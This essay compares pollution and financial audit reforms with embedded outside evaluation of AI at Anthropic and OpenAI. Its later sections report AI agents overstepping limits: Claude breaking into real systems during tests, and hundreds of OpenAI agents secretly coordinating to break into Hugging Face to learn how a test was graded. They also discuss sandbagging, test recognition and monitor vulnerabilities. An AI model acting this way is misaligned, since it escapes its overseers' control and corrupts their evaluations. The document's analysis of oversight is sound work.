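Staff from engineering colleges did the backchecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned the top rate and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest, which kept the average rate at 45,000 rupees. Near the end of that year, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with real pollution in both groups.

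### What the backchecks found

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their reports were especially inaccurate for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boilers. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%.

The false readings clustered just below the particulate limit. Auditors reported 73% of plants at 75–100% of the limit, but only 19% of backchecks fell in that range. They also failed to identify some very clean plants. An auditor who skips the measurement to save money has to invent a number, and one slightly under the limit satisfies the client without looking suspiciously good.

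The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors found and reported about 35% of these violations. Under the new system, they found and reported about 86%. Some auditors probably still understated their results, since 39% of their particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

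About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, nonetheless describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

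The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly when the plant had reason to fear the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found a plant up to 50% over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

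The new system also did not increase the share of plants that filed audit reports. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed none in a given year, and there were signs that under the old system these included especially dirty plants.

### The same auditors under both systems

Audit firms volunteered for the new system, but the result cannot be due to honest firms being more likely to join. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Those firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new system, compared with a difference of 15 points across all firms.

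The evidence is less certain on a stricter measure, the gap between each report and its backcheck. For audit firms that worked under both systems, the improvement was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.12), partly because far fewer readings had a backcheck. A firm might also have sent its most careful staff to the plants where backchecks were likely, though the new terms would still have caused the improvement.

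In Gujarat, the same audit firms filed misleading reports for one set of plants and much more truthful ones for another. Regulators often respond to a bad audit by punishing the auditor, but replacing these firms with others on the old terms would probably have achieved little.

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every treated plant got all the parts and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. Random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Without backchecks, an auditor can keep a higher fee, or share it with the plant, and invent the readings as before.

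Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Reported pollution at the other plants did not jump. This suggests the payments made auditors more truthful, though it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

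The Gujarat audits were also unusually bad before the reform. A similar reform would have less to correct in places where auditors at least take their measurements.

### The part that Gujarat left out

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state. Software now matches auditors with plants, and the plants pay the fees, whereas research funds had paid for the audits in the experiment. But by 2019 the regulator still had not introduced on-site backchecks, according to 3ie. Its officials read the audit reports themselves, so they could spot a missing page but could not tell whether a reading just below the limit was real or invented.

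India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. They leave the auditors' pay to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). If the parts of the reform depend on one another, neither version is sure to produce the improvement measured in the experiment.

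### Two departments of a rating agency

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks bundled loans and bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold slices of each bundle to investors. The safest slices would lose money only if many of the loans failed together. Rating agencies graded the slices, with AAA as the top grade. The banks paid the agencies and wanted good grades from them.

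Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of one leading agency. The ratings department worked with the banks, set the initial ratings and was expected to help bring in business. The surveillance department monitored each CDO afterwards and had little role in winning clients. Both used the same mathematical model but estimated its inputs separately.

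The study covered 355 CDOs that the surveillance team had examined within 180 days of the original rating. On average, the team estimated the loans' tendency to default together to be about 15% higher than the ratings department had. It also judged the loans' quality to be clearly worse in 37% of cases and clearly better in 10%.

Later downgrades suggest that the surveillance department was right about the first of these inputs, joint failure. When its estimate was a full point higher on the agency's scale, the odds of a larger downgrade doubled. But the average gap was only 0.12 points, which corresponds to about a 9% increase in the odds. The department's harsher view of loan quality did not predict downgrades in the same analysis, so the department was more accurate overall but not in every respect.

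The conflict of interest is the most likely explanation for the disagreement between the two departments, though nobody assigned analysts to them at random. Surveillance worked later and might have had better information, but the departments also disagreed about bundles that were already complete at the first rating, and they disagreed before the market fell in 2007. Better resources don't explain the disagreement either, since people in the industry generally believed that surveillance had fewer staff and lower pay.

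The surveillance department resembles a central team in an AI company, because it had the same employer as the people it checked but no stake in the sale. Its greater accuracy is evidence that moving testers out of the business line can help even if the company still pays them. However, Griffin and Tang found no sign that the agency acted on the department's figures, under which about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for that grade. Like Microsoft's AI red team, the department could identify a problem but depended on others to act on it.

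Hiring a second outside firm did not solve the problem either. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. This fits better with agencies relaxing their standards to match a competitor's than with banks picking the more lenient agency. If the agencies had kept to their own standards, a second AAA should have been a sign of lower risk. An AI company that hires two evaluators who both want its next contract could get two favourable reports for the same reason.

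### Bias that auditors do not notice

A Gujarat auditor who wrote down a reading he had never taken must have known it was false, but Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that most bad financial audits result from unconscious bias. Accounting rules leave many decisions to judgement, such as whether to count a payment as income this year or next. An auditor who wants to keep a client accepts arguments for the client's version too easily, judges arguments against it too harshly, and sincerely believes the conclusion.

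If the three researchers are right, some popular remedies will not work. Penalties cannot easily deter people from something they don't know they are doing. Stricter standards help little because even slight ambiguity leaves room for bias, and requiring auditors to disclose a conflict could make them more biased, according to accounting professor James R. Martin's summary of the argument. The researchers wanted to remove the incentives, for example with fixed-term contracts that a client cannot end early. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, which Bazerman co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, made a similar case.

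Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which a company proposed doubtful accounting. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

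That is a modest difference, and the gap in a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, was not statistically significant. But the test was mild, since nobody's income depended on the answers and the consent form had warned the auditors that the study was about independence and bias. Many of them had also just come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, so they had particular reason to be careful.

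A second experiment tested whether people can set their bias aside when they are paid to do so. Its 112 participants, mostly young adults, played buyers and sellers of a company and the agents who advised them. Afterwards, the agents privately estimated the company's true value and earned extra money if they came close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, were biased towards their own side.

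The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by only $0.1 million. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were. The bonus for an accurate estimate was just $3, or $6 for those who bet, so these experiments do not show whether a larger reward would reduce the bias.

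The Gujarat experiment limits this argument. The same firms reported much more truthfully under new terms, which they could not have done if client relationships made honest reporting psychologically impossible. At least in that market, most of the false reporting responded to incentives.

The Gujarat experiment is weaker evidence against unconscious bias in general, because its auditors were reading instruments. An auditor who has measured the soot in a chimney has little room to interpret the result optimistically. The reform also took away the plant's power to choose and dismiss its auditor, which is close to what Bazerman and his colleagues had recommended. The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. Backchecks and pay for accuracy are good remedies for lying about measurements, but sincere, biased judgements may persist until someone other than the client controls the auditor's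 job.

### Do new auditors miss more?

Changing auditors regularly would prevent them from getting too close to a client, but each new auditor has to learn the business from the beginning. Smith writes in *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* that an auditor who stays for years may become "too cozy" with the company and less sceptical, but also learns its operations and systems, which makes misstatements easier to detect.

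Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared US companies cited for fraudulent financial reporting between 1990 and 2001 with similar companies that had not been cited. They found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client, and found no evidence that it was more likely after many years. They concluded that forcing companies to change audit firms could make audits worse.

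New auditors might miss fraud because they do not yet know where to look. But a company that plans to falsify its accounts also has a reason to replace an experienced auditor first, and companies in trouble may change auditors often. Either would make fraud common in an auditor's early years with a company, even if new auditors were just as good at finding it as experienced ones.

Singer and Zhang, however, found that misstatements lasted longer when auditors had been with a client longer, according to the business magazine CFO. Companies took a little under a year on average to correct misstatements when their auditor had been with them for three years or less, and about a year and a half when the auditor had stayed for 11 years or more. The researchers also studied companies that had to find a new auditor after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, since those companies had not chosen when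 to switch. The study counted only misstatements that someone eventually found, so it cannot show whether new auditors miss more of them altogether.

*Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* offers a way to reconcile such findings. Companies that keep an auditor for decades differ at the outset from companies that soon switch. The study followed the same pairs of auditor and client over time and found no evidence that audit quality rose or fell. The effects that earlier studies attributed to an auditor's length of service may instead reflect differences between companies.

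According to the University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long?*, a study of an audit firm's internal reviews of its own work found that quality fell after long service to privately owned companies, and also when the auditor earned large fees from the client for other services. It did not fall for public companies, probably because other pressures kept their auditors careful. AI evaluators may be more like the auditors of private companies, since few outsiders can check their work or sue them over it.

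The evidence therefore does not make a strong case for or against compulsory rotation, and governments have reached different conclusions. The European Union decided in 2014 to make companies change audit firms after ten years. The United States requires only the partner in charge of the audit to change, after five years, and in 2013 Congress blocked an attempt to go further.

Gujarat's old system already required plants to change auditors every three years, and auditors still concealed most violations. A plant could choose another lenient auditor, so the rule did little to reduce the value of a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, someone else should assign the auditor for longer than a year. If an evaluator tested an email assistant for three years and the company could neither choose nor dismiss them, they would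 have time to learn where the product tends to fail and wouldn't have to please anyone to keep the work.

### Judging AI harms without a true reading

Only some of the Gujarat reform can be copied directly, because no instrument can measure whether a summary of a clinic's message is dangerous. In contrast, two technicians who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number.

Backchecks would still work for the parts of an AI test that anyone can repeat. Suppose an evaluator reports that the email assistant obeyed hidden instructions in 12 of 1,000 test emails. Someone else can send the same emails to the same version and count again. The assistant's answers vary, so a second count of 15 would mean little, but a count of 40 would need an explanation. Repeating the test would catch an evaluator who had skipped the tests or misreported the results. The company would have to keep the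 tested version available, because the team releases a new one every few weeks.

Repeating the test would not show how serious the 12 failures were. One doctor may call a summary dangerous and another may call it clumsy, and both may be honest. If an evaluator's pay depended on matching the second doctor's judgment, it would reward agreement rather than accuracy, and evaluators might learn to leave out concerns that a checker was unlikely to share. The spot checkers who felt that OpenAI's GPT-4o update was slightly off would have scored badly under this scheme if the checker had relied on the company's standard tests. Accuracy pay is therefore the hardest part of the reform to transfer.

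A regulator could plant a flaw so that it knows what an evaluator should find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For example, the regulator could give an evaluator a version of the email assistant that drops the word "not" from one medical message in fifty. This would show whether the evaluator finds and reports that kind of flaw, but not whether she would notice a harm that nobody had thought of.

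A regulator can also measure evaluators' bias without knowing the right answer. The accounting cases in Moore and colleagues' study had no clearly correct solution, but the researchers randomly assigned who had supposedly hired each auditor, so they could attribute the gap between 29% and 21% to the client. A regulator could give the same chatbot conversations to two randomly chosen groups of evaluators, one hired by the developer and one paid from a common fund. If the developer's group consistently rated the conversations as less harmful, the regulator would know that the payment arrangement affected the ratings, though not which group was closer to the truth.

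Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally requires no measuring instrument, and these measures matter more where audits rely more on judgement. However, it is difficult to find enough evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the experiment's first year, all certified for the same standard tests. Far fewer groups can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, and some may already work for its developer or a rival. If only three groups are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, a random draw between the other two still prevents the developer from picking the more lenient one. But the developer could restore much of the old incentive to be lenient by later hiring either group for other work, so the rules would have to cover future contracts as well as the audit fee.

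## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside evaluators. The field is so small that both companies use METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Until 2026, evaluators like METR usually tested a nearly finished model for a short time and on the developer's terms. In autumn 2026, both companies began admitting some of them as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company over time with access similar to an employee's, though the two companies have interpreted "similar" rather differently.

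### Testing a nearly finished model

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, the company reported that American and British government institutes and groups such as METR had examined its o3 model. They received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the final launch candidates.

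Some outside evaluators ran their own tests. For GPT-5 in 2025, these covered risks including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. OpenAI let several groups read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This helped them spot sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

Other outsiders checked OpenAI's methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and alter, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could turn it into. Few groups outside the largest AI companies have the equipment to repeat this experiment, so METR and others reviewed the procedure and its results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. Outsiders can evidently improve a test they lack the equipment to run if the developer shares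 enough detail.

Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything about unreleased models, and one contract excerpt that OpenAI has released treats the contract's terms as confidential. An evaluator that signed this contract could not freely tell readers what it had agreed to. If its report didn't mention a risk, readers could not know whether the evaluator had found nothing or had agreed not to look.

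### Harms that appear before the final model

Testing the final model comes too late to prevent some harms, because AI companies use new models internally, often long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could use that time to corrupt its successor. Apollo Research, which specialises in studying AI systems that covertly work against their developers, argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

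Other harms come from a company's procedures. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. An evaluator with access only to the finished model might have learned how well Claude could hack, but would have had no reason to check whether someone else's test was connected to the internet.

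Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal this. An evaluator who can read records of how staff use a model has a better chance of detecting it, because those records include ordinary work, which gives the model fewer signs of a test.

Outsiders had begun to see such evidence before autumn 2026. Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review that METR (2025) published. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they used internally, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But these were separate projects, and neither gave METR a lasting place inside a company.

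### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei compared them to the regulatory supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

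OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they made a weaker pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The older kind of testing could arguably have met that pledge.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company lets in outside evaluators. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the evidence about its models could help attackers or competitors, so it can't publish all of it. Evaluators can study that evidence and publish their conclusions. This is a good reason to involve them, although readers have to trust their judgement about evidence that readers can't see.

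By mid-October, six METR employees were working at Anthropic. Anthropic was also using SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo Research and METR, it chose Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the computations inside AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the arrangements.

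| Evaluator | What it examines | Staff or time |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Six people |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to escape or weaken human control | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later the monitoring of AI agents | Two assessments, the second only provisionally agreed |
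| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. METR can set its own priorities there, but only within one training run, and OpenAI promised Apollo Research access to selected models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to start it. But he argues it doesn't meet Altman's promise, and notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning that promise.

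### Selection, pay and ownership

Both companies chose their evaluators, which may encourage leniency, as it did in Gujarat's pollution audits. Funding from other sources reduces this pressure. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page, so it should be able to survive without any one developer's fees. But it still needs access, and would have much less to offer as an evaluator of frontier models if the main developers stopped inviting it.

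Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team nonetheless works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is probably unavoidable if the evidence is too sensitive to leave the building, but it means Anthropic controls the tools METR uses there.

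Accenture has a different conflict of interest. Its main business includes helping companies and governments adopt AI, and a finding that frightened those customers could cost it more than it earns from evaluation. This experience can also be an advantage, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents it, since Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

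Goodfire is the least like an independent evaluator. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders value their independence, but because OpenAI might still buy the company, they have an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

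OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover disclosure of conflicts of interest. They also cover cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a company and its evaluator. Without one, an evaluator might be lenient with a company she hopes to join.

### Conversations with employees

Employees can tell evaluators where to look and may know about undocumented problems. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

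Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August, for example, the team can look for the gap in the system's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, the team can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

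Requiring confirmation is defensible because casual remarks are often wrong or out of date. The approved list is harder to defend. An employee who isn't on it can't report bad news in confidence, and those with the worst news may have the most to fear from their managers. OpenAI could catch most errors by checking a draft report for accuracy, without knowing who had spoken to whom.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable too.

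OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not yet on the list. That helps when an evaluator already suspects that someone knows something relevant, but not when only the employee knows there is a problem.

Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and follow the decisions behind a model. If METR's access works that way in practice, it is much closer to what both chief executives promised.

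### Control over publication

Anthropic's terms changed within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes that did not affect its conclusions.

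Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the new terms. Anthropic can still remove non-public information, and it did so heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

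Anthropic therefore removed more when it had less power to do so. This is probably because METR had extensive private data for the November assessment, whereas the October review drew only on the company's internal risk report. Deeper access can improve an evaluator's conclusions but also make them harder for others to check.

METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a large improvement on a contract whose terms are secret, because readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned.

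Apollo Research has negotiated similar rights at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The two reasons can be hard to separate. For example, a chart showing that a monitor misses half of all attacks is unfavourable and would also help an attacker. Apollo Research can tell readers how a redaction affects their ability to judge its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to ask for too many redactions.

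### What the companies had not noticed

Some of METR's findings were new to the companies. In a project that METR published in March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found a number of novel vulnerabilities. Such quick results from so few people suggest that the companies' own testers had missed a good deal, although METR's summaries do not rank the vulnerabilities by severity.

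METR (2026) also found a mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had the survey answers and could have caught the error itself, but a reader of the published report could not have.

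The survey's design was a bigger problem than the miscounted answer. METR criticised its small sample, the framing of its questions and its lack of detailed answer options. A small sample can miss people who disagree. If 20 randomly chosen employees at a company all say that a model could not do their job, up to 14% of all employees there could still think that it could, at the usual 95% confidence level.

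METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, citing its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports of such automation. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's report to rely on. A reviewer who could check only the company's reasoning would have had to conclude that the claim was unproven.

In another case, METR's involvement helped before it had read any transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four break-ins by Claude. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found the fourth in a group that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is consistent with the Air Force's belief that developers take more care when they expect a capable outsider to check their work.

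### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew this when METR investigated the following month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* added an account of how and why the agents had done it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

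The remedy depends on what the agents are trying to find. If they are looking for the answers, a company can guard the answer key more closely. That would do little about agents trying to find out what the grader rewards, since they could look anywhere the company discusses its tests.

OpenAI could have investigated these questions itself, and perhaps did. But it had a strong interest in an explanation that made the break-in look like a simple accident, so the same findings are more credible coming from METR. Much of METR's value, like that of the government board that investigated Microsoft's 2023 breach, was in giving the public an account that the company had not written.

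### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. It based this rating on judgments that the models were unlikely to be very capable of covert action, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the damage from other kinds of misalignment.

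METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because Jurkovic and colleagues thought the models lacked the capabilities to do catastrophic harm. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

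If good safeguards keep the risk low, a more capable model may be safe too. But if the risk is low only because the models aren't capable enough, it may rise with the next model even if Anthropic's safety work stays just as good.

Anthropic knew about many of the weaknesses. In its report, the company warned that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other problems that the company disclosed, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. METR's main contribution was a different judgement about how much such weaknesses should count, and an outsider can more easily say that a company's argument is inadequate.

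A second dispute concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version of the August report said that research had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

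METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The published statement, "less than two", was literally true, but no estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models up to mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

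In this case, METR told Anthropic little new about the speed of Anthropic's research. The company had already found the evidence and reported it internally, and METR then helped by making the uncertainty public. According to NPR, the findings raised concern about companies using AI to build ever more powerful AI, and some people called for new regulation.

### Too few people and no settled method

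Six evaluators cannot read much of what a frontier company produces. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, an automatic first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely. Six evaluators each reading one transcript a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 12 years to read those. They have to rely on automated searches too, and if they use the company's own model, they may miss whatever it misses.

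Outside evaluators also have little time. METR described its October review as relatively lightweight, and Transluce has six weeks to judge a set of tests that OpenAI's staff know much better. An embedded evaluator can learn a company's systems over years, but a four-month pilot may end soon after the team has learned what to examine.

Evaluators also depend on the company to show them the right records. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Working inside the company helps because evaluators can use internal tools and talk to the people on a project, which makes the project harder to hide. The company can still hide a project more easily if it decides which models, records and employees the evaluators may see.

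More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only show that the model learned during training to pass such tests. METR's November assessment supports her point. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as METR's about how to combine it.

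Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is an attempt to make the claims more precise. It will assess four of them, which together would give good grounds for believing that OpenAI's models are not working against the company:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting control.
2. Strong tests do not make them do it.
3. They have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If they reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

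The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose that models attempted subversion five times and that OpenAI's monitors detect 30% of attempts. The chance that the monitors missed all five would be 17%. If they detect 90%, that chance falls to about one in 100,000. A clean record is therefore strong evidence only if somebody has measured how often the monitors fail. METR and Redwood Research began to measure this when they attacked the monitors.

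### Objections to METR

Gyges argues that METR is no real check on Anthropic, because it is too close to the company, too small, and works there only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing someone he had lived with or dated.

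The objection about social ties is serious, but an evaluator that met a strict rule against them might lack the necessary knowledge. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked or studied with people who build them. Requiring individual staff to disclose close relationships, and to stay out of work that involves them, would remove the worst conflicts without excluding the whole organisation. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that its ties have not made it uncritical, though nobody can tell which criticisms it would have made without those ties.

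The objection about revocable access is harder to answer. A bank's supervisor works for a government, so the bank can't dismiss him. Anthropic could end METR's access, much as it withdrew OpenAI's special access to Anthropic's models after a dispute in 2025. Doing so after such a public promise would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. That protection is weakest when a company has something to hide that would embarrass it more.

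METR also has no power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An agreement could at least require executives to read an evaluator's objections before a launch and record their response, which would make it harder for a warning to get lost between departments.

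Companies have a reason to limit access, since every additional organisation with sensitive information is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason to have evaluators work on company equipment in secure rooms, but not to restrict them to a list of approved conversations.

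### Two proposed standards

Readers need some way to tell a six-week visit from years of close scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | What an audit offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mostly about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice in January 2026, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
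| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word, and attention to risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic looks like a move towards level 2, because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's pilots also give evaluators private information, but each covers only part of the company. Neither arrangement could rule out deliberate deception.

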